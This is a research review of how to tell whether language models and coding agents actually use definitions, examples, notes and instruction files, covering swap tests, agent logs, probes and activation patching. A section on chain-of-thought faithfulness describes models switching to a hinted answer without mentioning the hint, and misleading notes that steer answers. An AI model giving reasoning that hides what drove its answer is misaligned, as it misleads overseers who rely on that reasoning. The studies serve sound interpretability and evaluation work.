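*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested models with every possible assignment of definitions to labels. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), classify posts about well-being (WELLXPLAIN), detect hateful language (HATEXPLAIN) and check claims against evidence (WICE).

The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing and −1 is complete disagreement. The first number in each cell is the score with every definition under its own label, and the second is the average over all other assignments of definitions to labels.

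| Model | e-SNLI | WELLXPLAIN | HATEXPLAIN | WICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.16 |
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.03 |

The meaning of these differences depends on the answer key for the misaligned runs. If the researchers kept the original labels, a model that ignored the definitions would get the same score in both conditions. But if they changed the correct answers to match the misaligned definitions, a model that followed the definitions perfectly would also score the same in both.

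Mohammadi and colleagues do not state whether they kept the original labels. They probably did, because they describe their measure as agreement with the ground truth and call it a misclassification when LLaMA-3 follows a moved definition.

The interpretation of GPT-4's result on e-SNLI depends heavily on which answer key was used. With three equally common labels, the definitions can be misassigned in five ways. Three of these swap two labels and leave the third in place, and a model that followed the definitions perfectly would average 0 on them against the original key. The other two move every label, and the model would score −0.5 on those, for an average of −0.2 over all five. Suppose that each of GPT-4's answers either followed the definitions or ignored them. A fall from 0.83 to 0.74 then means that about 9% of answers followed the definitions if the original key was used, but about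 91% if the key moved with the definitions.

Both conclusions appear in the paper. According to the abstract, models often default to internal representations, particularly in general tasks, but the discussion of the scores in the table says that models generally prioritise explicit definitions when the two conflict.

If answers were scored against the original labels, GPT-4's e-SNLI result fits the abstract much better than the discussion. Phi-3's fall from 0.20 to 0.06 on HATEXPLAIN could fit the discussion, since the same rough calculation suggests that Phi-3 followed the definitions more than half the time. But answers that matched neither mapping would also lower the score, and a single coefficient, unlike Mishra and colleagues' three counts, can't distinguish them from answers that followed the definitions.

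Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. Mistral-7B's e-SNLI score fell by 0.03 after the swap, but its score with correct definitions varied much more across the study. It was 0.51 in this test and 0.40 and 0.32 in two other parts, though the prompts may have differed.

In a separate test, Mohammadi and colleagues wrote clearly wrong definitions, including one that described a contradiction as a hypothesis that must be true if the premise is true. On e-SNLI, GPT-4 declined to answer because of the conflict. The other three models answered, and LLaMA-3 scored 0.08, compared with 0.36 with correct definitions. GPT-4 answered on the other tasks, and the wrong definitions lowered its score from 0.38 to 0.31 on WELLXPLAIN and from 0.44 to 0.31 on HATEXPLAIN.

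Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made GPT-4 cautious, though they did not test this. Whatever the cause, the refusal is direct evidence that a model can process a definition without following it, because the definition completely changed the output.

### Checks before anyone has labelled the texts

The swap tests above need documents with known answers, which are expensive to produce. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, propose four cheaper checks that a researcher can run first:

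- whether the model returns only labels that the codebook allows
- whether it can name the category when the text to classify is a definition copied from the codebook
- whether it can do the same with the codebook's own examples
- whether its answers stay the same when the categories appear in a different order

Halterman and Keith ran these tests on the BFRS codebook with four open models. Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B did well on the first three. All four models were sensitive to order.

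A model that can't match a definition to an identical copy in its prompt is unlikely to apply the codebook well. Passing this test is much weaker evidence that a model will apply it well, because matching identical text takes no understanding of the category. Mistral-7B passed, but Mishra and colleagues later found that the same version of the model followed reassigned BFRS definitions only 12.87% of the time. This low rate was evidently not due to an inability to find the definitions.

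A more demanding test requires known answers but does not contradict the meaning of a category's name. Halterman and Keith added a note to a category's entry saying that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added a sentence in support of elephants to the document. The correct label changes only when both additions are present, so a model has to label the document correctly with both additions, with either one alone, and with neither.

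No model can know this rule from training. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B performed poorly, which Halterman and Keith take as evidence that the models were not following the codebook. But some of the failures must have a simpler cause, because a model that misclassifies the unaltered document fails the test however it handles the elephant, and the two models' F1 scores on this collection were only 0.53 and 0.57.

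Both models also did worse when the category names were meaningless or swapped among the categories. Mistral-7B scored higher with the category names alone than with names and short definitions. The full codebook, which also had clarifications and examples, still gave the best result, so the researchers declined to draw a general rule from this.

### The dispute over random labels

Researchers had an earlier version of this argument about the random labels that Min and colleagues put into solved examples. The labels lowered scores only slightly, and by even less when they kept the true proportions of the categories. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reported in response that the drop varied greatly between datasets. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) then tested examples chosen for their similarity to the test question and found that random labels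 lowered scores significantly on almost every dataset.

Part of the disagreement came from the choice of test. Random labels contain no new mapping, so even a model that uses them has no rule to follow and may reasonably fall back on its prior knowledge. If researchers flip the labels consistently, for example by marking every positive review as negative, the examples teach a different rule. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) makes this distinction explicit. The researchers still expect the ordinary answer when the labels are random, but expect the flipped answer when the labels are flipped.

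*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports a test in which the examples in the prompt have flipped labels, but the model's answers are scored against the original labels. On a task with two possible answers, a model that scores 80% with ordinary examples should score 20% if it learns to flip every answer. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell to chance but not below it, and only larger models clearly learned to flip their answers.

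The evidence for smaller models is mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't override the usual meaning of a label. The main evidence is an override rate of exactly zero. But even a model that flipped every answer would score zero, because an answer counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped one, which always differ.

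He also reports that with eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 90.4% to 47.4%. The other 52.6% of its answers matched the flipped labels, but because there were only two labels, the model may have followed the examples half the time or been guessing. On a news task with more than two categories, 20.8% of answers matched the flipped labels, 43.9% matched the ordinary ones and about 35% matched neither. The examples clearly influenced the model's answers, but it did not learn the new rule.

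*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that all the models tested, including two with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks where the text itself contained the information needed, so model size is not the only factor.

This work contradicts the broad claim that models ignore the labels in examples. Researchers still disagree about how far examples can override what a model learned in training. Kossen and colleagues, whom Krishna Kumar quotes, held that examples can't fully overcome the effect of label relationships learned in training. Mishra and colleagues' relabelled examples, by contrast, redirected up to 91% of the affected answers. The definition-swap tests described above covered models only up to GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, so they can't show what the largest models of 2026 would do.

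### Misleading text and the room for a score to move

When true information has little room to raise the score, false information can still show that a model reads its input. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write six short notes for each of 6,828 science questions. Two were helpful, two were on topic but irrelevant to the answer, and two were misleading. For a question about which figure of speech a passage used, one misleading note described a paradox as a kind of exaggeration.

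All three kinds of note averaged between 34 and 37 tokens. Two models answered the questions with one note at a time, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each of the two notes of each kind.

| Model | No note | Helpful | Irrelevant | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 96.2 | 97.1, 94.3 | 94.7, 94.7 | 79.9, 77.3 |
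| Qwen3-8B, without | 86.4 | 90.3, 85.9 | 85.5, 85.5 | 76.2, 74.3 |
| Hunyuan-7B, with reasoning | 83.1 | 89.3, 84.7 | 82.5, 82.7 | 71.2, 68.6 |
| Hunyuan-7B, without | 70.1 | 81.6, 71.4 | 73.3, 72.8 | 69.7, 63.5 |

Qwen with reasoning already answered 96.2% of the questions correctly without a note, so a helpful note could raise its accuracy by at most 3.8 points. The first helpful note raised it by 0.8 points, which on its own could suggest that the model hardly used such notes. But a misleading note of about the same length and in the same place lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 points. Irrelevant notes lowered it by only 1.5 points, so most of the drop from the misleading note came from its false content.

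Hunyuan without reasoning is only an apparent exception. The first misleading note lowered its score by just 0.4 points, but irrelevant notes raised its score by about 3 points, for reasons the experiment does not explain. The model therefore scored more than 3 points lower with the misleading note than with irrelevant ones. Without this comparison, the effect of the note's false content would have been almost invisible.

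The loss also depended on what else was in the prompt. When Qwen received a helpful note along with a misleading one, its accuracy with reasoning fell by only 3.2 points. Qwen was more accurate with reasoning than without it under every kind of note, although reasoning increased its loss from false notes. Zhao and colleagues stress that reasoning made the models more vulnerable to such notes.

### When a contradiction looks like a mistake

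A person given a codebook that defined ASSASSINATION as a clash between two crowds would probably assume that someone had mixed up the entries, and would go by the names. A model may likewise process the definitions but reject them as implausible, and its answers would then match the old mapping just as if it had never processed them. GPT-4's refusal shows that a model can reject a definition openly, but the counts in a swap test can't show how often a model does so silently.

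A test can also introduce contradictions by accident. In He and colleagues' swap test, the instructions and sample answers in the prompts still contained some of the old names. Swapped images have a similar weakness, since a model given one of Elliott's shuffled photos might in principle have ignored it because it didn't fit the caption.

Azizi and colleagues avoid the contradiction by using meaningless names. They call the options A and B, swap the definitions between the two letters, and check whether the model's chosen letter changes too. Both prompts make sense, so neither gives the model evidence of a mistake. But this design doesn't test how a model behaves when the options have their familiar names, which researchers often want to know.

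Azizi and colleagues ran a second experiment on VON, one of the classifiers they studied. VON normally receives the definitions without the names, so renaming the options has no effect on it. Without altering the model, they added the names to its input and then made names and definitions conflict. Its accuracy fell from 0.8511 to 0.2281. VON could apply the definitions, but it stopped doing so reliably when its input also included conflicting names.

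It is often better to use a contradiction that a sensible reader would accept. Halterman and Keith point out that real codebooks already disagree. CCC counts a rally in support of a person as a protest, while CAMEO, another scheme for coding political events, excludes such rallies. Neither definition looks like an error, and a researcher could give a model the same articles with each one in turn to see whether the supportive rallies change category. The wrong definitions in Casanova and colleagues' toxicity study were similar in that they came from other real datasets, and they moved the labels in the expected direction.

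Such a test would also come closer to measuring what most researchers need to know. Mishra and colleagues note that their audit measures whether a model uses a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it responds to a change in what a definition covers.

### Following a definition without needing it

A model can follow swapped definitions perfectly without needing the ordinary ones. Suppose the bus company's model follows the exchanged definitions on all 200 complaints. This shows that its answers depend on the content of the definitions when they conflict with the names. When the company restores the ordinary definitions, they agree with the names again, so the model might give the same answers as it would with the names alone. To find out whether the model needs the definitions, the company has to remove them.

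The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Mistral-7B followed reassigned definitions at similarly low rates on CCC and BFRS. Yet the ordinary codebook left its F1 score flat on CCC and raised it by about .10 on BFRS (95% interval .085 to .114). The model evidently gained from BFRS entries that clarified vague names, even though it seldom followed entries that contradicted the names. A researcher who saw only the swap result might have deleted the BFRS codebook and lost that gain.

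## Coding agents that work differently and succeed equally often

A classifier returns one label per text, so researchers who want to know whether it used a definition can examine little besides its labels and their probabilities. A coding agent is a language model that can search and edit a software project's files, run commands and read the results. It may take dozens of steps on one task, so it leaves a much longer record. Logs of these steps provide process measures, which describe how the agent worked rather than whether it succeeded. If added information changes which commands the agent runs, the change will appear in the logs even if the success rate stays the same.

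A difference between two logs still has to be compared with the differences between repeated runs of the same task, because an agent seldom takes the same steps twice. Logs also contain so many things to count that a few will differ by chance. The most convincing process measure is an action that the agent is told to take in the added information and would hardly ever take otherwise.

### Instruction files that agents follow

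Many software projects contain a file written for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It may describe how the code is organised, name the tools to use and explain how to run the tests. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave four agents bugs to fix and features to add in real Python projects, and counted a task as a success if the agent's changes passed that task's tests.

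Some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a public collection based on popular projects. A language model wrote the instruction files for these projects. Another 138 tasks came from CTXbench, a new collection based on less popular projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. The table shows success rates on CTXbench in per cent.

| Agent's model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
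|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

On SWE-bench, agents solved an average of 48.8% of tasks without a file and 48.3% with a model-written one. Neither the model-written files nor the developers' files made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. For the developers' files, the reported *p*-value of 0.21 implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to +6 points, so a worthwhile gain remains possible. Agents also did significantly better with the developers' files than with the model-written ones (*p* = 0.038), which suggests that the files' contents affected success.

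Gloaguen and colleagues have softened their main claim since February 2026. In the first abstract of *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, they wrote that the files "tend to reduce task success rates". According to InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding*, success at that time fell by an average of 3% with model-written files and rose by an average of 4% with developers' files. For a workshop, they changed the wording to "no improvement". In the latest version, they report that the files do not generally improve success, and that neither the small loss nor the small gain is significant. They first warned that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder, and now add that the files are useful for specifying unusual coding practices.

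The logs are strong evidence that the agents used the files. With model-written files, the agents took an average of 2.5 more steps per task on SWE-bench and 3.9 more on CTXbench, and the cost per task rose by 20% and 23% respectively. They also ran more tests and searched and read more files. Any long text in the prompt might have some of these effects, so the agents' use of tools named in the files is better evidence. They ran uv, a program that manages Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

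Part of that contrast may come from differences between projects. A project whose instruction file mentions uv probably uses it throughout, so an agent might find it in the project's other files. But Gloaguen and colleagues also compared runs with and without an instruction file, and the agents used uv and project-specific tools more often when they had the file. Unrelated text of the same length is very unlikely to have led them to those particular tools.

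Gloaguen and colleagues tested the effect of content more directly by removing one topic at a time from the model-written files and rerunning GPT-5.2. Removing the instructions about testing significantly reduced the average cost per task, from $0.47 to $0.37 on CTXbench and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench. The success rate fell from 68.1% to 66.7% on CTXbench and rose from 54.4% to 57.7% on SWE-bench, but neither change was significant. The agent had evidently followed the testing instructions, which raised the cost without measurably affecting its success.

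The instruction files' descriptions of how each project was organised did not help agents reach the files they had to change any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer, because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt.

To test whether the files were redundant, Gloaguen and colleagues removed the other documentation, including example code, from the CTXbench projects and reran three of the four agents. Model-written files now raised success by 2.7 points on average. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.8-point loss, which included Sonnet 4.5, an agent they left out of the new test to save money. With the documentation in place, these files had given the other three agents one extra success in 414 runs, a gain of 0.2 points. Removing the documentation therefore increased the benefit by about 2.5 points.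 If the files were redundant, the benefit should increase, but an increase this small could also be due to chance.

### When the agent lacks the skill

An agent can also follow instructions but lack the programming skill to benefit from them. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, checked whether this explained the failures of two agents. The tasks came from three Python projects: a package manager, a toolkit for the cloud service Firebase, and a specialised compiler called opshin. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, three times each in three conditions, for a total of 288 runs.

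Khatri removed the original AGENTS.md from the projects in every condition. In the first, the agent received no replacement. In the second, its prompt contained the full text of the file. In the third, the agent could consult a set of documentation pages on demand. For opshin, these pages contained the same text as AGENTS.md, but for the other two projects they were about 10 and 18 times as long.

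| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 58.8% (30 of 51) |
| File in the prompt | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Pages to consult | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

Equivalence tests put every difference between conditions below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but Khatri stresses that the study was not powered to establish equivalence. In a simulation of a study with 17 tasks, a true effect of 30 points reached significance only 57% of the time. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take 120 to 200 tasks. Running the same tasks more times also helped in the simulation, contrary to the claim that it would make little difference. Going from 3 to 10 runs per task raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

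This small study could produce a bound as narrow as 10 points because, on most tasks, each agent either always passed or always failed, whatever the condition. These tasks contribute differences of exactly zero, which narrow the interval. But the method estimates uncertainty by resampling the tasks in the study, so it can't account for a kind of task that the study happened to miss. If one task in ten depended entirely on the file, a random sample of 15 tasks would include none of them about 21% of the time.

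Some tasks could show an effect for only one of the agents. Claude Code passed one package-manager task in all nine runs, while Codex passed it in six. On another, Codex failed all nine runs and Claude Code passed four. Khatri had added four tasks because Codex passed them only some of the time. Codex passed 7 of 12 runs on these tasks without a file and 5 of 12 in each of the other conditions. Khatri concludes that the files do not help even on tasks where they could, but a difference of two runs is weak evidence either way.

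The failure analysis covers runs that failed only one to four tests. In one, the agent wrote a complete optimisation for the compiler but introduced a bug. In another, the agent only retried after a failure, when it should have renewed a login credential in advance. A third agent learned a rule from the code but connected the check for a related case incorrectly, and a fourth task required difficult reasoning about data types. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in writing the code, not facts about the project that an AGENTS.md could have supplied.

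If that is right, the agents would have failed these tasks even if they had used the files perfectly. But the line between skill and knowledge is less clear than Khatri suggests. A file could have told the agent to renew credentials in advance, and Khatri describes the gap in the third case as one of "exact behavioral specification", which people can write down. The analysis is better evidence that the existing files lacked what the agents needed than that no file could have helped. Khatri leaves open whether files written for a particular task would do better.

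In a follow-up, Khatri reran two of these tasks, for 36 runs in total. Codex failed all 18 of its runs. Claude Code failed one task in every condition. It passed the other in two of three runs without a file, one of three with the file in the prompt, and none with the pages. The file did not turn consistent failure into success on any task.

The logs did contain one sign that the files had influenced Claude Code. The opshin file includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt and 1.67 times when it could consult the same text as a page. The average run took 2,689 seconds without the file, 2,066 with it in the prompt and 2,032 with the page. A user who pays by the hour might well keep the file just for the shorter runs, even with the same success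 rate.

Khatri calls this finding exploratory. It came from a search through the logs after the main analysis, and the per-task comparison covers only four tasks. The number of full test runs fell on three of them and rose slightly on the fourth (*p* = 0.25), and one task accounts for almost half of the total decline. Khatri also describes the effect as dose-dependent, but both versions gave the agent the same text for this project, and the version shown at every step had the smaller effect. The finding is worth following up because the change matches a specific warning in the file.

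### Better steps in tasks that still fail

Both of those studies count a task as either passed or failed. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) scored individual actions as well, though in customer service rather than programming. Their agent talks to a simulated bank customer, looks up the bank's rules and changes the customer's records. The researchers gave it three skill files, which describe the bank's procedures, how to handle the conversation and how to search the documents.

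Five models attempted 97 tasks in two settings, once with the skill files and once without in each setting. In one setting, the prompt already contained all the documents needed, and in the other, the agent had to search for them. A write is an action that changes the records, such as closing an account. With the skill files, the share of writes with the correct details rose in all ten combinations of model and setting, by 1.2 to 11.1 points. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each combination, all ten would move in the same direction only 0.2% of the time.

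The agents completed whole tasks about equally often with and without the skill files. Across all ten combinations, they completed 73 tasks only with the files and 71 only without them. Lim and colleagues attribute the lack of change to how the tasks are scored. The tasks require a median of eight writes, and one mistake usually fails the whole task, so an agent can correct one write and still fail because of another.

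All-or-nothing scoring is only part of the explanation, because it can also magnify small improvements. With the skill files in the prompt, DeepSeek-v4-Pro's share of correct writes rose from 72.2% to 79.0%. If a task needed eight writes and errors occurred independently, the chance of getting them all right would double from about 7% (0.722⁸) to about 15% (0.790⁸). The model completed 46% of tasks without the skill files and 48% with them. Errors must therefore be concentrated in certain tasks, and the skill files probably corrected writes mainly in tasks where other errors remained. Alternatively, the agent may have attempted fewer wrong writes, which would raise the share of correct ones even if it completed no more of the required writes.

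The nearly equal totals of 73 and 71 also combine different results from the two settings. With the documents already in the prompt, the agents completed 36 tasks only with the skill files and 49 only without them. When they had to search, the numbers were 37 and 22. Neither imbalance is significant alone, but the difference between them is (*p* = 0.016). Lim and colleagues conclude that the skill files make up for information that the agent lacks and add little when it already has the documents. Because every model attempted the same 97 tasks, the outcomes are not fully independent and the true *p*-value is probably higher.

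One model did significantly worse with the files. With the documents in the prompt, Haiku 4.5's success rate fell from 25.0% to 15.6%. It also changed records before verifying the customer's identity less often, in 15.6% of tasks instead of 41.7%. A bank might prefer the more careful agent even though it completes fewer tasks.

These results bear on Khatri's distinction between skill and knowledge, because a file can describe how to work as well as supply facts. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (*Demystifying Agent Skills*, 2026) condensed earlier attempts at computing tasks into skill files and studied how agents used them. They attributed 65.7% of the cases with skill files to "procedural anchoring", where the file keeps the agent to a reliable sequence of steps, and only 4.5% to supplying missing knowledge. A file may therefore help even when an agent fails for lack of skill.

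Jiang and colleagues also increased the number of available skill files from 5 to 100. The share of files used by the agent that were the right ones for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate hardly changed. In some runs, the agent opened the right file and still failed, and in others it succeeded with a related file.

### Notes that arrive during the work

In their study of agents' notes, Xu and colleagues go further in separating these explanations by tracing individual notes through the logs. One agent, running on GPT-6 Luna, attempted 500 programming tasks with three memory systems, one of them in two configurations. It attempted each task four times in each of the four resulting configurations, for a total of 8,000 runs with memory, and four more times without memory. Some notes appeared in the prompt automatically, and the agent could search for others.

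The agents succeeded about 73% of the time with or without memory, but adding memory raised the average cost of a run by 9% to 293%, depending on the system.

Xu and colleagues used another language model to judge what the agent did with each note. The judge compares the note with everything else the agent could see when the note arrived, checks earlier steps for plans the agent had already made, and then follows the agent's later actions. An action counts as use if it relies on a specific fact or instruction from the note that no other visible source provides for the same purpose. It also counts if the agent credits the note, or if the agent changes course in the direction the note specifies right after reading it. Running the tests after a note recommends testing doesn't count, since the agent would probably have run them anyway. The judge has to cite the steps behind its verdict, and a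 program checks that it has read them in full.

Depending on the system, between 71.5% and 98.6% of the notes in an average delivery were irrelevant to the task. Of the relevant notes, between 51.3% and 79.7% showed no sign of use. Repetition explains only part of this, because 48% to 59% of the unused relevant notes in two of the systems, and 90% in the third, contained something the agent could not already see.

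These notes were new relative to the visible text, but the judge can't check what the model learned in training. The tasks come from 12 public Python projects, so the model may have already known some of what was in the notes. The judge also can't detect that a note was used unless it left a visible trace, so it would wrongly count a note as unused if the note only made the agent more confident in an existing plan.

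The judge can also make the opposite error and credit a note for something the agent would have done anyway. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts describe what happened in a run, not what would have happened without the note. The judge was given the correct solution to each task, which might have helped it recognise useful notes but might also have biased it towards crediting notes that resembled the solution. Even with the solution, it could not determine the effect of 213 of the 714 notes that the agent acted on. To measure a particular note's effect, researchers would have to restart the agent several times from the step before the note arrived, both with and without the note.

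The judge's verdicts, if correct, explain the flat success rate quite well. Among the runs with a known result, only 383 contained a note that helped, which is less than 5% of the 8,000. Of these, 260 were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four of its runs without memory, so there was almost no room for improvement. Another 79 were on tasks that it had never solved without memory, and it solved them in only 6 of those runs. The remaining 44 were on tasks with mixed results. Helpful notes can therefore have turned failure into success in at most about 50 runs (the 6 successes plus these 44), or 0.6% of the total. This limit is approximate because a task that the agent solved four times out of four might still fail on a fifth attempt. The 95% intervals for the change in success are too wide to distinguish a gain of that size from zero.

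In one failed run, a note helped the agent repair one of two related faults, and a check confirmed that the repair worked. The agent decided to leave the other fault, although the note recommended fixing it. In a successful run, a note about a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of the program, but the agent discovered the mistake a few steps later and solved the task. Of the 16 runs in which a note did harm, 5 succeeded.

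The flat success rate therefore includes tasks where the agent left notes unused, tasks where the notes repeated what it could already see, and tasks where a note helped but the agent then failed for another reason. In two of the systems, 78% and 88% of deliveries repeated notes that were still in view. A developer could cut those repeats to save money. Relevant notes that the agent overlooks may need clearer wording or better timing, but neither change would do much for an agent that follows a good note and then can't finish the repair.

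## Evidence from inside the model and from its written reasoning

Xu and colleagues' judge could credit a note only when its influence appeared in the agent's visible steps. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also look for influence that doesn't appear in such steps. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers (successive stages of computation) produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The definitions can affect an answer only by changing these activations.

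### From probabilities to probes

The probability of an answer is the easiest of these signals to obtain. A rise from 0.90 to 0.97 shows that the content of the definitions affected the output, but not how, provided that an unrelated page of equal length does not cause a similar rise.

Attention weights determine how much information each token receives from each earlier token. If 30% of the last prompt token's attention is on the definition of "delay", information could flow from the definition to that token, but it may be trivial, or later layers may discard it. A low weight is just as ambiguous, because information from the definition may have passed into the words of the complaint in an earlier layer, and the last token can then receive it from them.

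Attribution scores estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer. Many use the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if the word's representation changed slightly. When there are two possible answers, the probability *p* of one of them changes with its log-odds at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at *p* = 0.9999. So a definition that helped make the model almost certain can get a score near zero. Scores based on the log-odds avoid this problem, but they still describe only small changes around the actual input.

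A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a layer's activations. The bus company could run several hundred complaints, half with a twenty-minute rule in the prompt and half with a fifty-minute rule, and train a probe to tell which rule each prompt contained. If the probe succeeds on new complaints, the information reached that layer. The model may still not have used it, since the probe can pick up a pattern that has no effect on the rest of the network. Elazar and colleagues made this distinction in 2021. In their method, amnesic probing, researchers remove the decodable information from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

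A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than what the researchers intended. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, gave two models mathematics problems, then repeated the ones each model got wrong with a hint that named the right answer. They kept the solutions where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. A probe distinguished these solutions from ordinary correct ones with scores of 0.752 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.835 for Qwen-2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the ordinary solutions came from problems the models had solved unaided, which were probably easier. Probes that had access only to the question scored 0.646 and 0.664, so part of the signal probably came from difficulty.

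Angdembay and colleagues also trained a probe to separate honest mistakes from wrong answers with unfaithful explanations, then pushed Llama's activations in the direction the probe found. This flipped the result in 22% of cases, compared with 8% for an equally large push in a random direction. They treat the test only as a sanity check, because it covered 51 cases, needed a very large push and used a single random direction for comparison.

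### Patching one prompt into another

Activation patching tests whether the information affects the rest of the model. Suppose a passenger complains about a twelve-minute wait. Prompt A contains the twenty-minute rule. Prompt B replaces the rule with an unrelated sentence of the same length in tokens, so that later words have the same positions in both prompts.

1. The researcher runs prompt A and saves all the activations. The model gives "other" a probability of 0.80.
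2. She runs prompt B. "Other" now gets 0.10, and the model answers "delay".
3. She runs prompt B again, but at one layer and one token she overwrites the activations with those saved from prompt A. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. She records the new probability of "other". If it is 0.66, the patch has restored (0.66 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 80%, of the difference.
5. She repeats this for other layers and tokens.

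The results show which positions carry the rule's influence at each layer. In the early layers, patches might work only at the words of the rule. In later layers, they might work at the words "twelve minutes" and then at the last token, where the model produces its answer. A patch at the last token of the final layer is uninformative because the answer depends on nothing else, so the patch always restores the whole difference.

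Step 3 shows that the saved activations are enough to shift the answer in an otherwise unchanged run. To test whether they are also necessary, the researcher can put activations from prompt B into the run with the rule. Overwriting activations can disturb a model whatever the new values are, so she also needs a control, such as a third prompt with a different unrelated sentence. If its activations raise "other" just as much, the content of the rule isn't responsible.

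Patching can trace the effect of added information only when the model's output differs between the two prompts. On a forty-minute wait, the model might answer "delay" with a probability of 0.9999 under both prompts. Every patch will then appear to do nothing, because there is no difference to restore. Researchers therefore choose items where the information changes the output, and their findings may not hold for other items.

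### When deleting a part changes nothing

Researchers also delete parts of a model, for example by setting their output to zero or to an average value. The answer can stay the same even if the model normally uses the deleted part, for a reason similar to why accuracy can stay the same when a model uses added information.

Suppose one attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens, adds 2.0 to the log-odds of "other" when the twenty-minute rule is in the prompt. The total log-odds are 1.4, a probability of 0.80. Deleting the head should lower the log-odds to −0.6 and the probability to 0.35, so that the model answers "delay". But a later head that contributed little before now adds 1.5 more. The log-odds fall only to 0.9, the probability is 0.71, and the answer is still "other". The test therefore makes the deleted head look dispensable, even though it provided most of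 the support for "other" in the original run.

McGrath and colleagues described this kind of compensation in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found that the repair is usually incomplete and varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers can expose the full loss of 2.0 by deleting the head while holding the later parts at the values they had in the original run. But this measures only the head's direct contribution to the output, not its effects through later parts.

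Mueller argued more generally in 2024 that counterfactual tests miss causes when several are each sufficient for the result. Tests that delete text instead of parts of the model miss causes in the same way. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested models on questions that typically require facts from two articles, with five retrieved passages in the prompt. For 51 questions, at least two of the retrieved passages supported the answer. Removing one of these lowered the F1 score of the answers by about 0.2 on average, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. In seven of the 51 cases, removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both did.

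### Deleting the model's own reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Every word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so the reasoning is in effect information the model adds to its own input. Researchers have asked whether the answers depend on this reasoning, and have faced the same difficulties.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a 175-billion-parameter model questions from eight multiple-choice tests and collected 100 chains of thought per question. They cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. In a second experiment, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In the table, the scores for both experiments are 0 if the answer never changes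 and approach 1 if it nearly always does.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Truncation score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
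| OpenBookQA (science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

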